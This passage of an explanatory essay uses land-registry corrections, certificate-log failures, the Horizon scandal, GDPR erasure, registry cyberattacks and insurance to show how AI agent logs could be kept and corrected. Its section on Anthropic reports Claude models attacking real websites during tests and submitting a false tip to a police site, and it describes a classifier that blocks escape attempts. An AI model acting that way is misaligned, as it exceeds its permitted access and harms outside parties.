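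The second mistake hid the first by making the register consistent. A search for overlapping titles would previously have exposed the conflict, but now the register showed only the wrong owner. The 1904 plan was still available to prove where the triangle had started, which is a good reason to keep old versions of a record.

The Parshalls bought number 29 in 2006 and asked for a correction in 2008. The owners of number 31 relied on adverse possession, a rule that could then give land to a person who had occupied it for 12 years without any right to be there. An adjudicator and a High Court judge both accepted this. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the owners of number 31 had a registered title to the triangle and so had every right to park on it. The 12 years had never begun. It would have been unjust to leave the mistake alone, the court decided, even though the losing side had enjoyed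 exclusive possession for over twenty years, as Xu (2013) points out in *What do We Protect in Land Registration?*

### A correction that missed the copies

Companies House, which keeps Britain's register of companies, once made a mistake that is especially relevant to computer records. In January 2009 a court ordered that Taylor & Son Ltd, a Manchester company, be wound up. An examiner at Companies House recorded the order against Taylor & Sons Ltd, an unrelated steel fabricator in South Wales dating from 1900.

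The order gave no company number, so the examiner should have rejected it under a policy introduced in 2003. But he thought the policy was training material, and his managers had never enforced it. He searched for the company by name and picked the wrong one. He handled about 200 documents that day, roughly one every two minutes.

Staff at the Official Receiver's office, which handles compulsory liquidations, had already confused the same two companies and telephoned the Welsh firm's managing director, Philip Sebry, to tell him that his company was in liquidation. His solicitor corrected the mistake, but the staff still sent the order to Companies House without a company number.

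The false entry went onto the register on Friday 20 February. The firm's accountant noticed it on Monday morning, and Companies House had cleared it from its online services by 2:39 that afternoon. But on Saturday it had sent the entry to subscribers of its three data feeds, including the credit agencies Experian and Equifax. It did not mark the first feed as corrected until 10 March, and the other two had no mechanism for altering an entry. Suppliers stopped giving the firm credit. It went into administration on 9 April, seven weeks after its bank had agreed to increase its borrowing limit by £750,000.

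In *Sebry v Companies House* (2015), Mr Justice Edis found in the High Court that a company had collapsed because Companies House mistakenly recorded a winding-up order against it. He held that the registrar must take reasonable care not to record such an order against the wrong company, but need not check whether information from others is true. Osborne Clarke's *The £9 million Companies House typo* (2015), published before the court had fixed any damages, put the claim at about £9 million.

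An operator whose log feeds other systems should therefore record who received each entry and send those recipients any correction to it. Each feed also needs a way to transmit corrections.

### How accurate is the English register?

HM Land Registry sets a target for reducing the frequency and impact of errors in new entries. In 2025–26 it aimed for a 5% improvement in quality and achieved 11.7%. Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity* reported that it had achieved only 2% against the same target the year before. That was the first year the registry collected the data.

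If each figure is a reduction from the previous year, the combined reduction is about 13.5%. But neither figure gives the number of wrong entries. The same percentage reduction could apply to an error rate of one in a hundred applications or one in a thousand, which at about 4.6 million applications a year would mean 46,000 or 4,600 errors.

Applicants also make many mistakes. The registry typically sends out about 800,000 requests a year for information or clarification that better applications would have made unnecessary, at an estimated cost to the property sector of £17 million. It sent about 108,000 fewer last year and is adding automatic checks that run before an application is submitted. Similarly, a harness could compare the amount in a draft log entry with the bank's confirmation before writing the entry.

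### Rectification and the owner in possession

English law treats a correction more cautiously if it would harm a registered owner's title. Under Schedule 4 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, a court or the registrar can alter the register to correct a mistake, bring it up to date, or give effect to a right that registration did not affect. The alteration counts as rectification only if it both corrects a mistake and harms a registered owner's title.

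Suppose the clerk's typing error has made Cara the registered owner of number 21, which belongs to Ivy. Putting Ivy's name back counts as rectification because Cara loses a title. But Cara gets no special protection, since Ivy lives there and Cara has never used the place. The registrar has to make the correction unless exceptional circumstances justify leaving the mistake.

The result could change if number 21 were an empty plot. If Cara believed the plot came with her new house and built a garage on it, she would probably be an owner in possession. She would have the same protection as a buyer who moves in after a forgery, so a correction would need her consent unless she was at fault or it would be unjust to leave the mistake. This principle comes from earlier law, according to the official notes to the Act. The Court of Appeal applied the older version to the triangle in Chelsea and found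 that the injustice of leaving the mistake outweighed possession.

In *Walker v Burton* (2013), a couple who bought a manor house had also been registered by mistake as owners of the lordship of the manor and 362 acres of moorland. According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, the lordship entry was corrected, but the Court of Appeal let the couple, who were in possession of the moorland, remain its registered owners. Estates Gazette's *The Court of Appeal has refused to correct a mistake* explains that a correction would have left the land with no known owner. In *Rees v 82 Portland Place* (2020), a court also decided that it was not unjust to leave a registry error in place, this time over a tenant's claim to a 90-year lease extension, Estates Gazette's *Non-rectification of land register was not unjust* reports.

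Schedule 4 doesn't define "mistake", and Hicks, writing in The Lawyer, describes the complex litigation that followed. In *NRAM v Evans*, the Court of Appeal decided that whether an entry is a mistake depends on the position when the registry made it. The same test would be useful for agent logs. If the log recorded a valid grant of authority on Monday and the finance manager withdrew it on Tuesday, Monday's entry was right. The log needs a new entry for the withdrawal, but labelling that entry a correction would wrongly suggest that the agent had no authority on Monday.

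### One wrong bit in a certificate log

A registrar can replace a wrong entry with a right one, but the keeper of an append-only log can't, so even a trivial hardware fault can be impossible to repair. This happened in June 2021 to Yeti 2022, one of the public certificate logs run by the company DigiCert. Andrew Ayer, whose monitoring program detected the failure, explains it in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021).

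His program downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries, computed the root of the Merkle tree, and got a different answer from the root that the log had signed. Ayer traced the difference to entry 65,562,066. If e is that entry, its correct digest is

h = H(e)

The log had built its tree with h′, a value that differed from h in a single bit. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit.

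DigiCert could have repaired the log by finding a replacement entry with the digest h′, but hash functions are designed to make finding one infeasible. It could also have signed a new root for the same 65,569,149 entries, but the log would then have had two signed roots for one size, which monitors look for as a sign of cheating. DigiCert instead made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

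Ayer found the bad bit by flipping each bit of the correct digest in turn until the result matched the tree. The match is also strong evidence that nobody had swapped the certificate for another one. A SHA-256 digest has 256 bits, so the chance that an unrelated digest would differ from the correct one in exactly one bit is 256/2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 2²⁴⁸.

Web users did not notice the failure because browsers require each certificate to carry receipts from several logs. Browser developers set this rule because they expected some logs to fail, and seven already had. Since then, DigiCert (2023) has retired its Nessie2024 log over another flipped bit, and Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that a third DigiCert log had "unrecoverable errors".

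Spare copies can help if only the stored entries are faulty. *Oak 2022* (2022) reports that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs and retrieved the correct data for all of them from a copy kept by Google. Yeti's problem was different because the log had already signed a root that included the error.

A firm that keeps an agent log could reduce this risk by having a second computer recalculate the root from the stored entries before anyone signs it. If someone signs a bad root anyway, the firm can close the log and start another whose first entry contains the old root and an explanation. Inclusion proofs for the other entries in the old log would still work, since h′ is just another digest in the tree.

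### Correcting the £40,000 payment

Most mistakes in an agent log will be simpler. Suppose the purchasing agent pays £40,000 on Monday, but a fault in the harness makes the log show £4,000. The software computes a valid hash of the wrong amount, so the hash chain still passes verification. On Friday Maya Reed, who works in accounts, compares the log with the bank statement and finds the error.

She should leave the old line alone and add a new one. BTW Media recommends the same practice for internet address registries. The two entries might look like this:

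| Field | Entry 5,120 | Entry 5,187 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Payment | Correction |
| Amount | £4,000 | £40,000, replacing £4,000 |
| Corrects | – | Entry 5,120, with its digest |
| Reason | – | Harness dropped a zero from the bank's reply |
| Evidence | Bank's payment reference | Digest of the bank statement |
| Written by | Harness | Maya Reed, accounts |
| Approved by | – | Finance manager |
| Time written | Monday 10:02 | Friday 15:30 |

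The word "replacing" matters, because a program that simply adds up the amounts would otherwise report £44,000. The firm could instead record an adjustment of

£40,000 − £4,000 = £36,000

and let the program add everything up, as bookkeepers often do. Either method works if every program that reads the log follows it.

The old line is worth keeping because people and software may have acted on it. Suppose the grant also limits the agent to £50,000 a week, and the payment tool uses the log to calculate how much is left. After Monday's payment it should allow another £10,000, but it allows £46,000. If the agent spends all of that by Friday, the week's total will be £86,000. Reed's correction won't recover the extra £36,000. But if she had overwritten the old entry, the tool would appear to have ignored a clear limit, and an investigator might blame the wrong software.

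Keeping the old line also creates a problem because it can't point to its own correction. Adding a link to entry 5,120 would change its digest and break the chain. A supplier or an auditor who receives only that entry, with a valid inclusion proof, will therefore believe that the payment was £4,000. Without a separate index that leads from each corrected entry to its correction, Reed's correction would be about as useful as Anglin's deed. The log needs such an index, and the checking program has to consult it every time.

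Corrections can also be wrong or dishonest. The Land Registry made its second mistake about the triangle while updating its own plan, and an employee hiding a theft could "correct" a true £40,000 to £4,000. The entry in the table therefore cites the bank statement and names a second person who approved the change. When a correction affects somebody else's rights, the firm could go further, as Schedule 4 does. If its contract with the steel supplier makes the log conclusive, the false entry implies that the firm still owes £36,000, so the supplier should be told about the correction and be able to object before it takes effect. Correcting a misspelt tool name doesn't require this procedure.

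A public list of corrections also helps a court or customer judge how accurate the log is. If a firm checks all of 10,000 payments against its bank statements and corrects 12, they know that at least 0.12% of the payments were logged wrongly. If a log has no corrections, it may be very accurate, or nobody may have checked it.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

If Reed had never found the fault, the firm's bank account would have held £36,000 less than the log implied, and she might have been accused of taking the money. Something similar happened to people who ran British post offices. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls in their branches, and more than 900 of these people were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Mayer Brown (2025) reports only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon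 arrived in 1996. The software was faulty, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer evidence out of criminal trials in England and Wales unless the prosecution could meet certain technical requirements. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the Post Office wanted the change, according to the Law Gazette. After the repeal, courts relied on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a presumption that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

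The ministry has also argued that the presumption was not the real cause. In a statement quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing, it blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which had prevented the accused from challenging Horizon effectively. Those failures were serious, but they don't rule out the presumption as a cause. A defendant who must produce evidence that a system is faulty usually depends on the system's owner for it, so under the presumption the owner benefits from not looking very hard for faults.

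Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence, including on whether to treat software-generated output differently from ordinary digital material such as text messages. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment to the bill that a group of peers proposed in February 2026. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) explains that the amendment would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. One of its supporters, Lord Arbuthnot, argued that evidence from a computer is hearsay, according to Parallel Parliament. A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

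As of 10 March 2026 the presumption was still in force, and the peers were discussing changing it through the rules of criminal procedure instead of the bill. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish complained that this left an "absurdity" in place and asked whether the civil rules would change too. The answer matters for agent logs because most disputes about what an agent bought or paid will probably be civil.

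A hash chain would not have helped the people whom Horizon accused, and might have made the false shortfalls more convincing to a jury. The presumption is especially unsuited to agents' software, because an unmodified harness has dropped tool calls from its own record. English land law also gives great weight to an entry, but it provides a procedure for correcting mistakes. A court that starts by trusting an agent log should at least expect the log's owner to disclose known faults, past corrections and any outside record of the same events. In Reed's case, the bank statement would show that £40,000 went to the supplier and that she took nothing.

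### Erasing personal data but keeping the hash

Some entries need to be deleted even though they are accurate. The EU's GDPR and its British counterpart give people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. If the purchasing agent pays a self-employed welder, the log may contain the welder's name and bank details, and deleting them from a hashed entry would break the chain.

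The usual answer is to keep those details out of the log from the start. The firm stores them in a separate file, x, together with a long random value, r. The log contains only the digest

d = H(r, x)

When the welder asks for erasure, the firm deletes x and r. The chain still verifies because the software computed it from d, which hasn't changed.

The firm has to delete r too, or somebody could still find the details by hashing guesses. A British sort code has six digits and an account number has eight, which makes 10¹⁴ combinations. A good graphics card can make ten billion guesses a second, so it could try them all in under three hours. Sharif's tombstones, which keep the digest of a deleted record, are open to the same attack if someone can guess everything the record contained.

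The method works only if everyone who received x and r deletes their copies. An auditor who kept them can still match the welder to the entry, and the operator may not know who else received them. Companies House had this difficulty with a correction. An erasure is harder to verify because nobody can prove that they have no copy left.

It is also unclear when the leftover digest stops being personal data, which under the GDPR depends largely on whether somebody could reasonably link it to a person. The digest alone may reveal nothing, but the entry around it still shows the date, time (14:07) and amount (£2,315.60) of a payment, and the bank has a statement with the same details and the welder's name. Removing the amount and time as well would make the link harder to find, but would leave the auditor with almost nothing to check.

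Erasure can destroy evidence that somebody needs. A fraudster who set up a sham business under their own name might ask the firm to delete the business's details soon after being paid. The GDPR has exceptions for legal claims and for records that the law requires a firm to keep, so the firm could often refuse until the time for a dispute had passed. The firm would have to set that period for each kind of entry, since a log meant to last indefinitely has no retention periods.

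The hardest case is an entry that names the wrong person. Suppose the log records that the firm blocked a payment to the welder on suspicion of fraud, when the payment was to somebody with a similar name. A correcting entry would leave the false accusation in the log, and the welder has a right to have inaccurate data corrected. The firm could delete the name from the separate file, keep the digest, and add a note that it had identified the wrong person. But if a bank had already refused the welder a loan because of the original entry, the welder might need the deleted name to prove why.

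## Who guards, checks and pays for the record

People can correct a record only if it still exists. Between December 2024 and July 2026, cyberattacks put the land registries of Ukraine, Slovakia and Romania out of service, and each took weeks to restore.

### Restoring Ukraine's registers

On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack disabled the registers of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which manages about 60 state databases. Officials suspect hackers working for Russian military intelligence, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. Clerks went back to paper for births, marriages and deaths, but sales, gifts and mortgages of real estate stopped.

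Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024) reports that the hackers said they had destroyed everything they reached, including backups on servers in Poland. The prime minister told parliament that the state had backups of every register with data up to 18 December, the day before the attack. Interfax-Ukraine's *Premier says restoration of Justice Ministry registers will take one to two* reports that he expected repairs to take one or two weeks.

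The real estate register took a month to restore. Notaries could record wills and powers of attorney again by 30 December. Civil registration followed on 4 January and the company register on 9 January, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. The ministry announced on 20 January that the real estate register was back, but notaries and registrars had to wait a few more days while staff updated the data.

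Notaries had carried out some procedures without access to the registers, and the ministry gave them five business days to enter those procedures. Such an entry needs both the date of the act and the date it was registered. Anyone who relied on a search made between those dates would have missed the act.

The justice minister said that no data had been lost, but *Ukraine* (2025), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised owners to check their entries and keep their title documents ready in case a registrar needed them to restore a missing entry. Title registration is supposed to spare people from keeping old deeds, but here the deeds served as a backup outside the hacked system.

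Ukraine later changed its custody rules. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2025) announced that the state must keep backups of its databases inside the country, though it may also keep backups abroad. Companies and agencies that store state data will also face audits.

### Slovakia and Romania

Hackers attacked Slovakia's land registry on 5 January 2025 and demanded €12 million to unlock the data, but the state did not pay. In TASR's *Opposition*, opposition MPs who had met the registry's head said that the registry had four backups, the latest from 3 January, and that the hackers had compromised one of them. One MP thought that comparing the copies would guarantee good data.

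Backups made on different days should differ, which makes them harder to compare. A checkpoint held by an outsider would help. If a copy's entries produce the root in the checkpoint, that copy is intact up to the checkpoint, whatever the other copies contain.

The registry also needed clean computers. Up-to-date ownership records went online on 28 February, 54 days after the attack, on replacement and improvised systems, but the online application forms still did not work. TASR's *Land-registry Services with Updated Data to Be Restored on Friday* reports that the registry's new head doubted the government's cybersecurity unit would let it reuse backups of the compromised systems, because they might contain malware.

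Slovakia's Supreme Audit Office had reported major flaws in the registry's information system in 2019. It later found land offices using twelve outdated, unconnected systems. Slovensko.Digital, a civic group that monitors government IT, complains that the public still has no full account of what caused the attack.

The attack on Romania's land registry on 14 July 2026 led to a dispute over what had survived. Romania Insider's *Romania confirms ransomware attack on cadastre agency, no timeline for full recovery* (2026) reports the government's statement that the hackers had encrypted and deleted part of the infrastructure that ran the registry's applications, but had not compromised the central database. A week earlier, the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor had reported in *Hekerji izbrisali zemljiško knjigo, trg nepremičnin obstal* (2026) that the hackers had erased the whole register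 and claimed to have reached the backups. If an outsider had held a checkpoint from 13 July, the registry could have proved the government's account by letting that outsider recompute the root.

The main application restarted on 11 August, at first only for registry staff and notaries (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s land registration application e-Terra restarted after ransomware attack*). The registry could not yet issue extracts, the documents that show who owns a property (Ilie, 2026, *Aplicația e-Terra a fost repornită parțial*).

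A firm that keeps an agent log faces the same risks on a smaller scale. If the log gains one entry a second and an attacker destroys the original two days after the latest backup, the firm loses 172,800 entries. A checkpoint from just before the attack would show how many entries are missing, but nobody could use it to rebuild them. The firm therefore needs full copies as well as checkpoints. At least one copy should be inaccessible with any password that works on the original, because the same administrator's login could otherwise delete every copy, even one stored in another country.

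The firm also has to decide what its agent may do while the log is down. Ukraine stopped property sales but kept registering births. The purchasing agent could keep reading invoices and recording them in a temporary file, but make no payments until the log was working again.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and sets a minimum time for keeping the records. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. Both articles allow for other laws that set a different period.

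These rules are not yet in force. Zhao gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. Legislators postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively.

Even then, the duty would probably not apply to the purchasing agent, because paying a company's invoices isn't on either list. An agent that screened job applicants would be covered, and its operator would have to keep logs. But Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or an outside custodian, and Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about the system. The IETF draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but an Internet-Draft creates no legal duty.

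The six-month minimum is also short for a record that may be needed in court. In England a supplier normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so a firm that deleted its logs after six months could lose its evidence long before a claim arrived. Privacy is a better reason than storage for keeping less, because at Agent Flight Recorder's entry size, one entry a second for six years takes up about 97 gigabytes.

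The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, generally within fifteen days of becoming aware of them. A provider that never reads its logs may not become aware of an incident for a long time.

### Property Alert and the 1.1.1.1 certificates

Someone has to notice a false entry before anyone can challenge it. HM Land Registry receives around 18,000 requests a day to update the English and Welsh register or create a new title, too many for owners to watch. Its free Property Alert service emails subscribers when someone makes certain searches or applications affecting a property they have chosen.

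If Ann has signed up for alerts, she may hear about Ben's forged transfer before the registrar acts on it. She would have to act quickly, because many applications are completed within days and an alert doesn't block them. She can also ask for a restriction on her title, which stops a transfer from being registered unless a lawyer certifies that the seller is the owner.

Certificate Transparency logs publish every entry but rely on others to check them. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for a company's website, the company can find it in the public logs, but only if somebody looks. A case that came to light in September 2025 shows how easily such a certificate can go unnoticed.

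Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a popular service for looking up website names at the address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who held the matching private keys could have impersonated the service to software that trusted Fina, which included Windows but not Chrome, Firefox or Safari. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests and that the keys had never left its control.

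The certificates were in public logs, but nobody discovered the first one until about eighteen months after it was issued. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts customers to new certificates, but it did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare had also not turned on alerts for all of its own names because the alerts were too noisy.

Property Alert avoids this by sending each warning to someone with a reason to care, although it misses everyone who never signs up. A firm could do better by making alerts automatic and limiting them to unusual payments, since people would soon stop reading alerts about routine ones. For example, if the purchasing agent pays a familiar supplier at a new account number, the payment system could notify both the finance manager and the supplier, using contact details that the agent can't edit.

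### Incidents at Anthropic

An AI developer may have far more records than it can read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

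At that scale, even a very accurate search produces mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in a million, reviewers would have to read 481 false alarms along with the four real incidents.

The transcripts were useful for experiments as well as detection. Anthropic's researchers edited one to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could study it. The company also reported that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so these cases don't show whether the logs would have survived such an attempt.

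Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described model actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

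The police site also had a record of the tip, which it had received and marked as spam, but readers of that entry would have had little reason to connect it with an AI test. The complaint about late reporting suggests that the police learned of the connection from Anthropic, so the evidence that identified Claude probably came from the company's own records. If every message an agent sent to an outside site had named the agent's operator, the police could have asked the operator about the tip in July.

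Anthropic has since added a classifier that acts before anyone reads a transcript. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Registries, like AI companies, can be slow to disclose breaches. In March 2026 thieves took more than 600,000 real estate records from Lithuania's Centre of Registers, and the government did not disclose the theft for one or two months, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. The prime minister said she had known since early April but could not speak while prosecutors were investigating. Agent operators will sometimes have the same excuse, so a contract should specify who must be told of a breach, and how soon, even during an investigation.

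### State compensation and its limits

Guarding and checking will not prevent every loss. In England and Wales, HM Land Registry pays for many losses caused by mistakes in the register. The amount it paid for fraud and forgery in 2025–26 was 38% of all such payments, which implies a total of about £2.5 million. BTW Media puts the previous year's total at £6 million.

This insurance is cheap. Compensation for the year averaged roughly 53p per application to change the register and took about 0.5% of the registry's £500.6 million revenue. Most claims arise from ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong boundary on a plan.

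Schedule 8 of the Land Registration Act 2002 limits the guarantee. People get no compensation for a loss caused wholly by their own lack of proper care, and less if they were partly to blame. Even an innocent owner may get less than the property was worth when they discovered the mistake. Suppose Ann's house was worth £400,000 when the registrar mistakenly put Cara's name on the title, and £500,000 when Ann found out. If Cara keeps the house, Ann's compensation for losing it can't exceed £400,000, apart from interest and costs.

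Australian funds set other limits on compensation. New South Wales does not cover the part of a loss that was caused by a solicitor's or conveyancer's fraud or negligence and is covered by their professional insurance. Victoria refuses compensation if the claimant's own lawyer or agent substantially contributed to the loss through fraud or neglect. Such limits shift the cost to the people best placed to prevent the loss, but a victim may have to fight an insurer before the fund will pay.

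### Title insurance

American recording offices don't guarantee titles, so buyers and lenders get title insurance from private companies. The buyer pays a single premium, and the policy covers defects that existed when it began, apart from those it lists as exceptions. If Ann sues Cara over the forged deed, Cara's insurer pays for her defence and compensates her if she loses the house.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that title insurers' losses on claims were about 5% of premiums, compared with more than 70% for property and casualty insurers generally. Title insurers say few claims arise because they spend the money on searching the records and fixing defects before they issue a policy. That is partly true, but around 70% of premiums went to the agents who sold the policies. Buyers usually accepted whichever insurer their lender or estate agent suggested, so there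 was little pressure on prices.

A recording system does not need private insurers. Iowa banned the sale of title insurance in 1947, and a state agency there has sold its own title guarantees since 1985.

### Who could pay for agents' mistakes

Anyone setting up a compensation fund for agent records would first have to decide which losses it covers. Land registries compensate people for mistakes about who owns a house, but not a buyer who paid too much for one. A register of agents could likewise compensate a supplier who relied on an agent wrongly marked "verified", but not a firm whose agent overpaid for steel.

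| Scheme | Who pays in | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| English indemnity | Applicants, through fees | Mistakes in the register | Losses due to the claimant's own carelessness |
| US title insurance | Buyers and borrowers | Defects that predate the policy | Listed exceptions and most later events |
| Possible agent fund | Operators, through a fee per grant | Wrong answers about authority | An agent's poor decisions |

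If p is the chance that a grant leads to a valid claim and L is the average loss, the fee has to be at least

fee = p × L

If there is one claim for every 100,000 grants and the average loss is £40,000, a fee of 40p a grant would cover the expected losses. A register with a million grants a year would collect £400,000 and pay ten claims on average.

A single software fault can cause many errors at once. A clerk who misreads a plan affects a few plots, but a faulty update to the register could return 1,000 wrong answers in an afternoon. If each led to a £40,000 claim, the total would be £40 million, or a hundred years of fees. A private custodian could promise to pay only up to a limit, and reinsurance or public money would have to cover the rest. There seems little reason for taxpayers to take on that risk before a register's error rate is known.

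Commercial insurers are still working out whether and how to cover AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs much worse than it did when assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a standard called AIUC-1. The standard calls for firms to log what their AI systems do in enough detail for someone to investigate an incident. Other insurers have become less willing to cover AI. Since January 2026, standard forms have been available in the United States for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

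A policy like Armilla's can pay only if somebody measured the system's performance at the start and recorded it afterwards, so the operator has a good reason to keep logs. Because the operator makes the claim, it also has a reason to distort them in its favour. For a claim over a £40,000 payment to the wrong account, the insurer should therefore want the bank's and the authorisation server's records as well. The insurer could also hold the log's checkpoints, because it would lose money if the operator rewrote an entry.

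An insurer that refused every claim where the log has a gap would punish firms whose software caused the gap along with firms that had something to hide. Under that rule, an operator using the version of SWE-agent that Dai and colleagues tested could have lost its cover without knowing that anything was missing from its log.
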